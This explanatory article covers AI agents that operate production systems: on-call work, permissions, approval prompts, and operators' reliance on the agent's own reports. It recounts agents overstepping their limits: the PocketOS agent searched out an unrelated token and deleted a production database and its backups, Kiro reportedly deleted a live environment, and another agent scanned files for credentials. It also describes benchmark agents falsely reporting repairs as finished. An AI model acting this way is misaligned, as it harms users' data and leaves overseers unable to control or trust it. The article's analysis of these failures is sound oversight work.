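# AI tools that run their developer's live systems, and the risk of letting them monitor themselves

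## What it means for an AI tool to run live systems

Several companies that build AI tools now use them to run their own live services. When an alarm goes off, an AI system reads the service's records, looks for the cause, and either tells an engineer what to do or changes the running service itself. Anthropic, Google and Amazon have each described such a setup. This kind of work long predates AI tools and has its own vocabulary.

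### Production systems and on-call duty

A production system is the live system that real users depend on, such as an online shop with its catalogue, checkout and link to the bank. Engineers also keep test copies, or sandboxes, where they try out changes on invented orders. If a change breaks a test copy, someone can restore it without customers noticing, but the same mistake in production turns away paying customers and may spread. In *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that an AI system's faulty action can do more damage than a human's, and do it sooner, because the software works so fast and at such scale. Engineers call the extent of the damage one faulty action can do its blast radius.

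Site reliability engineering, or SRE, is the job of keeping live systems working. Google began it over two decades ago, on the principle that the people who answer the alarms should also write the software that makes alarms rarer. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's SRE handbook, therefore caps purely operational work at half of an engineer's time. During an on-call shift, which may include the night, an engineer must be ready to work on the live system within minutes of an alarm, typically 5 minutes for a service that people use directly and 30 for a less urgent one. These response times depend on how much downtime the service is allowed. A service with a target of 99.99 per cent availability can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so it would miss that target if it went down and the engineer took 15 minutes to reach a laptop.

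### Six steps, and a checkout that fails

Suppose the shop's checkout begins to fail. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in this line of work, describes such a fault. A new version of the payment program keeps data in memory and never discards it. As the memory fills, the program stalls repeatedly to clear space, and payments slow down. When the checkout gets no answer in time, it sends the request again. The repeated requests add to the load, which slows everything further, and shoppers abandon their orders.

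Fixing this takes six steps. The first is to *detect* the problem. A monitoring program usually does this by comparing a measurement with a limit. Anthropic's *Claude on call* is an engineer's account of the AI agent that responds first when the company's code-testing systems fail. It gives an example of a detection rule: page the engineer if the error rate stays above 2 per cent for more than five minutes, unless new code is being released.

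An alarm shows only a symptom, so the next step is to *diagnose* the cause. In the shop, the rise in traffic looks like a rush of customers, but it comes from the checkout repeating itself. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), written from the team that runs Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro, lists four competing explanations for a single dip in availability: a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release, or a badly set alarm. The evidence for each is in a different set of records.

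Then the engineer, or the AI, must *decide* on a remedy. In a simulated outage that Google Cloud walks through, the problem is eased for users before the code is repaired. An AI tool chooses how by matching the symptoms to one of a few standard measures: send traffic elsewhere, restart, add capacity, or roll back (return the system to an earlier working version). Each has drawbacks. Restarting the payment program empties its memory and leaves the fault in place. Rolling back removes the cause, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes have gone out in quick succession, it may also undo a security fix made in between.

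To *act* is to issue the command that changes the live system. A wrong answer at this step can make a slow checkout stop working entirely. Somebody must then *check* the result. Zhao and colleagues count the shop as recovered only when the service meets its target again and the queues of work behind it have returned to an acceptable state. The alarm stopping is weaker evidence of recovery, because it also stops after a restart, while the memory starts to fill again.

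The last step is the *report*. The operator, meaning the person or team accountable for the system, tells colleagues what happened and hands over to the next shift. After a serious incident, the operator also writes a postmortem, which describes the incident, its causes and the repairs that follow. According to Google, an average incident takes six hours of work, from diagnosis to postmortem and repairs.

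Other authors divide the sequence differently. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Alex Palcuie borrows a four-part loop from fighter pilot training: observe, orient, decide, act. The survey divides the search for the cause into three stages and treats the check as part of the repair. When an AI does the work, the check and the report are worth keeping separate because the same system may make the change, judge whether it succeeded, and tell the operator about both.

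### Scripts, assistants and agents

A fixed script carries out instructions that an engineer wrote in advance, such as restarting the payment program whenever its memory use passes 90 per cent. It does this whatever the cause, even when a restart makes matters worse. But anyone can read the script beforehand and know what it will do. *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser's shorter companion to Google's white paper, states that AI need not replace conventional automation that already works.

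An assistant only reads information and gives advice. For example, a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, might search the shop's logs (the running record that programs keep of their own activity) and conclude that the latest release is at fault. A person then decides whether to act on that advice and types any commands.

An operations agent can read from a production system and act on it to complete a task. If the operator asks it to get the checkout working, it might look at payment times, then at recent releases, then roll one back and measure again, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. Zhao and colleagues say this distinguishes agents from older automation, in which a fixed pipeline takes every incident through the same steps. Some agents must wait for a person to approve each change, but others can act without approval.

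The difference between an assistant and an agent is in their permissions and has little to do with intelligence. The same model is an assistant while its account on the shop's system can only read data, and becomes an agent when an administrator lets that account write data. Kiro's on-call tool is close to the boundary between the two. Somarouthu reports that 96.9 per cent of its calls to other programs only read data, and that the team can put the rest behind controls.

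### Levels of automation

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) drew similar distinctions for cars, setting out six levels from no automation to full automation. The important break is between level 2, where the human still does part of the driving, and level 3, where the system does all of it under some conditions. Palcuie adapted the scheme to operations in his talk on 17 March at QCon London (2026), a conference for software engineers. He asks who detects the problem, who responds first, and who does the slower work of preventing a repeat. He also asks how widely the answer holds, because a system may cope with one carefully prepared service and fail on any other.

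Google and the survey have scales of their own, and the numbers do not match.

| Level | Palcuie | Papapanagiotou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Omitted | People investigate, decide and act | Software scores or ranks data that people supply |
| 1 | Software helps people detect problems | Software investigates; people decide and act | Software advises; people act |
| 2 | Software detects; people respond and write the repairs | Software acts once a person approves | Software chooses its own searches but can change nothing |
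| 3 | People and AI respond together | Software acts alone in well-defined cases | Software makes a limited change once a person approves |
| 4 | AI responds without people | Software handles whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones | Software makes reversible changes of kinds that people approved in advance |
| 5 | AI can do this for any service | – | – |

A "level 3" system thus waits for permission on the survey's scale and does not on Google's.

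Palcuie placed practice in March 2026 at level 3 of his scale. He says that Claude, Anthropic's model, does not fix its own incidents, mainly because it can misdiagnose them. The machines that run Claude store intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. When they lose that store, they must redo the work, and the graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Every time he showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that the company needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. An AI tool could make the same mistake with the shop's repeating checkout.

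Some practice has changed since, though it is hard to say how much. Google's agent, AI Operator, needs a person's approval for critical operations and acts alone on minor incidents. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, published in October, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) announced an on-call agent from the AI company Cognition and said that it had handled half of one customer's incidents from end to end. The figure comes from the seller and does not include the number of incidents or their severity. A month later, on DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, the founder of the software company OneUptime, said he would put an agent on call today but would not have done so six months earlier. In his arrangement, a person still reviews the repair before it goes live, and his host, Darin Pope, doubted that agents would fix problems and release the fixes without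 human involvement in the next few years. Systems in the research literature have even less authority to act. Of the 22 that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes. The survey finds no controlled test of outcomes in a live service for either of those two.

### Why companies want agents on call

The first advantage of these tools is speed. On New Year's Eve, with few staff at work, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. In a few searches, Claude traced them to about 200 accounts, each sending exactly 22 images, then found about 4,000 accounts opened at a steady nine a minute, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug. Somarouthu describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and a written diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, when by his account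 a human investigation would not yet have begun. Even that delay would use up all the downtime that a service with a 99.99 per cent availability target is allowed in a quarter, before anyone had repaired anything, which helps to explain the pressure to let the software act as well as diagnose. Google's firmest measurement, however, covers only advice. In a controlled comparison, Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 per cent.

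Palcuie calls on-call duty "a tax we levy on humans" because systems cannot yet maintain themselves. By Google's reckoning, a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on duty around the clock without overloading them, and night shifts harm their health.

The newest reason is the volume of code that AI now writes. Google's white paper describes organisations aiming for up to a fourfold increase in productivity. Anthropic says its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and its on-call engineer sees no way to keep up except with more agents. More changes mean more chances to break something, and the changes may also be worse. Arnaud Lagarde, an executive at the alerting company PagerDuty, says in ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’* that the growing share of code from agents makes systems more brittle. He cites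 a rise in events on PagerDuty's platform, which fits his claim, but more code would cause that rise even if its quality were unchanged. PagerDuty also sells an agent for the resulting incidents. Most of these claims come from companies that develop or sell such tools, but it is plausible that AI writes more software than people can maintain and that companies are using more AI to maintain it.

### When the developer is its own customer

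In the web shop's case, one firm builds the AI tool and the shop uses it. The shop's engineers oversee the tool, and if it breaks the checkout, the shop can demand an explanation from the builder or hire an outsider to find one. A developer that runs its own services with its own tool may be the builder, user, overseer and investigator at once. Somarouthu's team uses Kiro CLI to operate the service that carries every request from Kiro's customers, and Amazon ships the same program to those customers. The team's engineers write the tool's instructions, act on its findings and correct its mistakes.

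This closeness helps because the people who notice a fault in the tool can often change the tool. Palcuie mentions that Anthropic's researchers sit a desk away from him and that he helps train the models. The closeness also creates two difficulties that the shop does not have. A developer that explains how its agent failed is describing its own product to its own customers, so it has an obvious interest in how the description reads. The tool may also depend on the service that needs repair. Palcuie's speaker biography gives him "the unenviable task of having to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down".

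The remaining problem, which would exist even in a company with no product to protect, is that the operator has to oversee the agent but also depends on it to report its own failures. If the agent rolls back the wrong release, wrongly judges that the checkout has recovered and reports success, the same mistaken judgement has produced both the fault and the false report, and the operator needs another way to discover the fault.

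## How the tool gets its permissions, and what it can break

A wrong diagnosis does no damage until the live system accepts a command based on it. Whether it does depends on permissions that people set up beforehand, sometimes for a different purpose. Two agents, one at Amazon in December 2025 and one at PocketOS, a small company, in April 2026, reportedly had much broader permissions than their tasks required and used them to delete live systems.

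### From credential to command

Suppose the web shop's agent decides to roll back the payment program. A language model can only produce text, so it writes out the command. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads that text and, depending on its settings, may first ask a person for approval. The harness then sends the command to the shop's cloud provider along with a credential, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a key). The provider looks up the credential's role, which is a list of permitted actions. One role may only allow reading logs, while another may also allow restarting programs or deleting databases. If the list includes rollbacks, the provider performs the rollback without checking whether it is a sensible response to the fault.

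The easiest credential to use is the engineer's own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing their access to files, describes agents that work on the user's machine with the user's privileges. An engineer who can delete the shop's orders then gives the agent the same ability, even if the task is to correct a spelling mistake on the home page.

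A company can instead give the agent fewer permissions than the person it works for has. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help run scientific computations. It separates identity, which links an agent's actions to a particular user, from authorisation, which determines which actions the agent may take without asking. By default, agents can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's project folders, but they need the user's confirmation for other changes. They must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because the agent's own settings are there, and an agent that could edit them might give itself more permissions.

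Even read-only access can let an agent make changes, because files often contain tokens, and an agent that can read a token can do whatever the token allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking anyone.

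### Least privilege and blast radius

The standard defence is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. If the shop's agent can only roll back the payment program, its worst mistake is a bad rollback, which the shop can reverse. An agent with all of an engineer's permissions could lose every order. A better model makes such a mistake less likely, but only narrower permissions limit how much damage a mistake can do.

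Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these, 42 per cent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases ended in a partial or total loss that nobody could reverse. People are more likely to write about a wiped disk than a small mistake, so these figures do not show how likely such damage is.

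Least privilege is harder to apply to on-call work than to most jobs, because nobody knows what a repair will need until somebody has found the cause. The failing checkout might need a rollback, more servers or a change to the database. An agent with permission for only one of these will be useless in many incidents, but permission for all of them gives it something close to the engineer's full role. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with the sandboxes that some harnesses put around coding agents. The sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, but did not protect the files inside them. Repeated requests to lift the restriction led users to switch it off.

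Permissions are also a crude way to describe a task, since permission to delete jobs, for example, doesn't specify which job to delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that an agent can respect its permissions and still do more than the task called for. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else.

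### The Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an Amazon AI tool, had contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report and AWS's response. According to four unnamed people, engineers let Kiro make changes in mid-December to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but these did not. Amazon employees described another recent incident involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but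 entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a correction within a day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It said the interruption had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

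| Point | Financial Times | Amazon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and date | A system that customers use, in mid-December | Cost Explorer, one region, in December | Agreed |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | Unverified |
| Permissions | The tool had the engineer's permissions | The engineer's permissions were broader than expected | Agreed that access was too broad |
| Deletion | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | No comment on this claim | Unverified |
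| Role of AI | The tool's changes led to the outage | The tool's involvement was a coincidence | Disputed |
| Second incident | A production outage at AWS involving Amazon Q | Nothing happened at AWS | Disputed |

Amazon accepts that a second incident happened but disputes where. The company first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. None of these statements establishes what part the AI tool played.

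The claim about the deletion matters more, and it comes from people the newspaper did not name. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the company never published it. The two accounts can both be true on this point, since a badly configured role could have allowed the deletion and Kiro could have chosen it.

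Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards. The two it has named are mandatory peer review for production access and staff training.

### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon is right about permissions, because a narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether the command came from Kiro, a script or an engineer. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made much the same point to TechTarget but was more critical, saying that "AI or not", engineers should not have that much access to production without peer review. Ordinary software can also do more harm. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

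The argument leaves out how the tool chooses its actions. A script follows fixed steps, so it never uses most of the excess permissions in an overly broad role, but an agent chooses its own steps and can choose deletion if its role allows it. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to remove a live service. An engineer might have done the same, but one who knew that customers were using the service would have had a reason to look for a less drastic option first.

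Amazon's comparison fails if an engineer typing the same commands would have needed a colleague's approval and the engineer using Kiro did not, because the outage could not then have happened by hand in the same way. If neither needed approval, the comparison holds, and the fault was a general gap in review that Kiro happened to expose. The Financial Times's account points to the first possibility. Amazon later made peer review mandatory, which is consistent with both.

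Amazon also does not say what the "user error" was. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so presumably somebody had either switched the requests off or approved the deletion. Staff had reasons to give the tool some latitude. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and was tracking adoption. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public reply gives no figures for mistakes made with or without them. The same argument came up again in March, when a reference to AI disappeared from an internal Amazon document about a series of incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

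None of these accounts include how quickly Kiro acted. The PocketOS deletion is a better case for judging how fast the tool acted and what a person would have done with the same access, because the customer and the cloud provider both published details.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task for the company in staging, its test copy of the system. The agent found a credential that did not match. According to The Daily WTF, which quotes the founder, Jer Crane, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume (in effect, a disk in the cloud) and creating it again. It then searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says the token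 was meant for adding and removing web addresses.

The token belonged to PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted its data, and it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the production database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car.

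Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything in the customer's account. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project or, if the customer chooses, only its staging copy. The fourth level, for outside apps, gives them the permissions the user explicitly grants. PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. With a staging-only token, the agent would have received an error message.

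When someone deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, in case the customer had second thoughts, but commands that programs sent directly took effect at once. Amazon's argument holds for part of this case, because Railway treated the agent's command like any other command with a valid token, and a script that sent it would have done the same damage. But a script would not have gone looking for the token, and an engineer using the website would have had two days to notice the mistake.

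Abdelwahab says agents also differ from people in more general ways. An agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift, and it often has a poor grasp of the difference between staging and production. People who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going. Railway stands to benefit from this explanation, but Anthropic had described two of the same failings a month earlier. Its March post lists agents that use a credential they happen to find and agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both.

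When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* quotes its admission that it "guessed instead of verifying". According to the text Crane published, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The model composed this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is clearer that the agent had standing instructions against destructive commands and that these did not stop it. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and other reports support him. Zhong and colleagues found instructions that the agent ignored, or that dropped out of its working memory during a long session, in 56 of their 290 reports.

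Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware later reported the recovery too. Early coverage that made the loss look permanent is out of date. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and The Indian Express reported a partial restoration with significant gaps. According to Railway, the command had extended to the backups and made them look unavailable, but the company also keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails. PocketOS's customers had to work without their records until the recovery. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours however the command arrives.

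### Why approval prompts wear out

The PocketOS agent deleted the volume without asking anyone. A harness can prevent this with an approval prompt, which shows a person the proposed command and waits for a yes or no. The prompt works only if the person considers the command before answering, and several measurements from 2026 suggest that people often do not.

Anthropic reported in March that users of Claude Code accept 93 per cent of such prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of a prompt to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per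 cent, refused it.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so engineers running their own production systems may well do better. Anthropic also published the result in support of a change to its product, which now lets an automatic check approve most commands. Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, and those who had already got through 50 may have been faster clickers from the start.

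Even an alert person may learn little from an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, finds that most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow "this action". The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not mention production or backups. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which the prompt would look routine however long the user studied it. An agent asks to build a program with an ordinary command, and a malicious component hidden in the program reads the user's private key during the build.

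Even people experienced with software approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who knew of none. The survey cannot explain why, though heavy users may both hear of more incidents and have more prompts to answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent.

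Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of a certain kind, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A user who only wants to stop answering the same question can therefore give an agent broad permissions.

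### Fewer prompts, in better places

The usual reply is that companies should ask users for approval less often and about more important matters. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this, since users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People do seem to engage more with a plan, but some of the gap must arise because a plan involves more choices than a command and gives users more to disagree with.

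People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. This is reasonable for work that goes wrong gradually. But at PocketOS, an observer would have had to notice and react within nine seconds, and stopping the agent after it had sent its one command would have achieved nothing.

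A tool that runs live systems must therefore ask for approval before any action that nobody can reverse, and it must ask for little enough else that people notice those requests. This is practical for on-call work. The Kiro team's on-call tool would need approval for only about three in a hundred tool calls if it could read freely but had to ask before every change. The files it can read must then contain no usable tokens, or it could find one and use it, as the PocketOS agent did.

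Showing people fewer permission prompts does not by itself make them answer better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which seven went beyond its instructions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who ruled on every action blocked about 60 per cent of the excessive ones. A second group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending and deletion. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. In a third group, an AI model approved the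 actions it classified as safe and left ten for the participant. That group blocked 54 per cent of the excessive actions, no improvement on the group that answered all 18 prompts.

The participants were laypeople doing everyday tasks for about 11 minutes, too short a time to tire them as a night shift would, and some of those who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended. The study is therefore a poor guide to how tired engineers behave. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people become attentive again once they get fewer prompts.

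The prompt's content may matter more. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that the prompt show whether the user could recover from the action, so that deleting a scratch file and deleting a database no longer look alike. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses similarly called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

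Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with its automatic check running. Amazon's mandatory peer review adds a colleague who is not in the middle of the task. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and a colleague who relies on the agent's explanation of the change could be misled by it. The same is true of an engineer at an approval prompt, who has often just read the agent's reasons for thinking the command is safe. Anthropic removes the agent's remarks before its automatic check evaluates a command, so that the agent cannot argue for approval. When the company tried leaving in those remarks, along with the output of the agent's tools, the check became worse at catching actions that went too far.

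## How the operator comes to depend on the tool's reports

An engineer who is asked to approve a command relies on the agent's explanation of that one command. Over a whole incident, the engineer may also rely on the agent to first describe the fault, report that the repair worked, and write the notes for the next person on duty. Anthropic has described its own on-call agent in enough detail for readers to work out what its engineers could learn at each step without the agent.

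### Anthropic's on-call agent, step by step

The agent looks after the company's continuous integration (CI) systems, which build each proposed code change, test it automatically and block it if it fails. In Anthropic's account, Sachin Malhotra, who built the agent, says a colleague messaged him at ten one evening to report that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared that morning when a feature flag (a setting that turns part of a program on or off without a new release) came on. Claude judged that the setting was safe to reverse, and the colleague reversed it. Three minutes later, Claude reported that the tests were no longer being skipped and that the error rate was back to normal. A person had noticed the fault, but almost everything else Malhotra learned about it that evening came from Claude.

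The alarms have fixed limits and go off whether or not Claude is working, but Claude helps set those limits. During the first few days of a new service, it studies the data and suggests extra rules and changes to existing ones that are too broad or too narrow. If a limit is set too high, no alarm goes off and the engineer has no reason to investigate.

Claude also reads every relevant alert and uses written criteria to decide whether to page the on-call engineer or wait until morning. Fixed rules trigger some pages, and anyone at the company can open an incident by hand. For the remaining alerts, an engineer who is asleep learns only what Claude passes on. People can still read the alerts in chat channels, but Claude reads them so that people don't have to do that tedious job.

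To diagnose an incident, one Claude agent sends several others to search the measurements, logs, code changes and chat messages, then combines their findings into a situation report. The first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes. Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. Engineers can still check the evidence by opening the same graphs and logs, but anyone who starts from the report starts with the evidence Claude selected. Malhotra says Claude's first answer is not always right but does not say how often it is wrong.

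People keep more control over deciding and acting. Most often, Claude proposes a code change, and the on-call engineer reviews, merges and releases it. Every change has a named human owner, needs approval and must pass the automatic tests. These checks are outside the agent, but the automatic tests run on the systems that the agent looks after. If 44 tests silently stop running, a bad change can pass.

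Malhotra has also built a separate agent that runs with his permissions and releases new features gradually. It typically sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for problems, and raises or lowers the share automatically. The agent therefore evaluates its own changes. Malhotra would learn of a problem only from the agent, unless it set off a fixed alarm or a user complained.

Claude checks a repair with many of the same connections and tools it used to investigate the problem. If one of them supplies out-of-date figures, or if Claude investigated the wrong service, the check can repeat the mistake. A preset alarm would still catch a symptom that somebody had thought to measure. For anything else, the engineer has to look at the graphs or rely on Claude's report.

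Claude then writes an account of the incident in a file called lessons.md, which it reads at the start of every new investigation. If a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the agent's permanent instructions. These entries can save the next engineer from repeating a search, but an error in one gives the next investigation a wrong starting point. Malhotra says Claude adds entries automatically, and he does not mention any human review of them.

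Claude also writes the daily and weekly handover notes, and another agent posts a bulletin, which anyone at Anthropic can read, on the state of the build-and-test systems. Engineers now check the bulletin instead of messaging the on-call team as they used to. Those messages interrupted the team, but they could also alert it to a fault it had missed, as the message about the 44 tests did.

Anthropic offers customers a kit for building a similar agent, but that version can only read live systems. It diagnoses incidents, alerts people and keeps its own notes, while a person has to carry out the repair. This limits the damage the agent can do directly, but a customer's engineer could still make the wrong repair because the agent's diagnosis was wrong.

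### Good searches and bad explanations

Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, finds Claude better at some of these steps than others. He calls it superhuman at gathering evidence, because it can query every source at once and does not tire of reading logs. His best example is the fraud it uncovered on New Year's Eve. Most of the suspicious accounts had been dormant since 28 December and had not yet sent any requests. Palcuie says he would not have called in the team that handles account abuse, and he had no access to the personal data needed to investigate. In that case, the agent's report helped him understand the incident better.

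Palcuie trusts Claude much less to explain what the evidence means. In one case, Claude kept mistaking the loss of stored results for a shortage of capacity. It was reading an accurate graph, but its explanation was wrong. Palcuie could correct Claude because he had seen this kind of failure many times, and he warns that a new colleague would immediately accept the capacity explanation. He can add a note about the lost results to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations".

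Claude's postmortems have a similar weakness, which is harder to see. Palcuie gives Claude the incident's chat channel, a transcript of the video call and a template. He describes the result as readable, convincing and about 80 per cent of the story. Claude tends to name a single cause, but real incidents usually have several, such as a bad release combined with an untested backup database, and Claude lacks the history behind them. Palcuie urges engineers not to share these documents until a person has reviewed them. He says he has seen "a loss of truth" when unreviewed ones spread through a company, and he warns that feeding them back to the model makes its later summaries worse.

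His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and a postmortem becomes official only after people have settled every item. This catches only errors in passages Claude is unsure about, and experiments on how well models judge their own work give reasons for caution. Palcuie has fewer reservations about using Claude for shift handovers, which he calls probably the simplest gain. On-call engineers already log their work in a shared channel, so Claude only has to summarise it for the next engineer and link to the original messages.

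### Repairs that agents wrongly declare finished

Palcuie's stories come from one engineer at one company. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of work systematically, with 20 repair tasks on running copies of three realistic applications: an online shop, business management software, and a workplace chat service that the researchers built themselves. Each task includes one or more planted faults and continuous activity from simulated users. The agent has limited permissions and an hour to find and repair the damage. It can read the system's measurements and logs but cannot alter them.

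A separate program then checks the repair without using a language model. For three minutes after the agent has stopped, this program tests whether speed, errors and the share of successful requests stay within limits taken from a healthy copy. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent has not damaged protected data or changed anything outside the task. A repair passes only if it meets all these conditions.

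Across 3,000 runs with ten models, the best combination of model and settings passed 64.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate across its settings, at 59 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 per cent. More reasoning made little difference. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

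Many agents stopped too early. In 595 runs of tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Even agents that took every correct action often failed. In 340 such runs, the only problem was that the service had not recovered when the agent finished. Sometimes a queue was still clearing, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records. Other agents made the right repair and then undid it with further changes.

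Declaring the work complete was also how an agent ended a run, so some may have done so without firmly believing they had succeeded. Fu and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the agent had to state whether the fault was resolved. An outside program restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success after running a test that happened to work just before the fault came back. On the ordinary version of the task, the same agent made and correctly reported all 17 repairs. The researchers intended this as a test of their checking program, and it covers one agent in an artificial situation, but it shows how an agent can make a false report after a real check that was too short.

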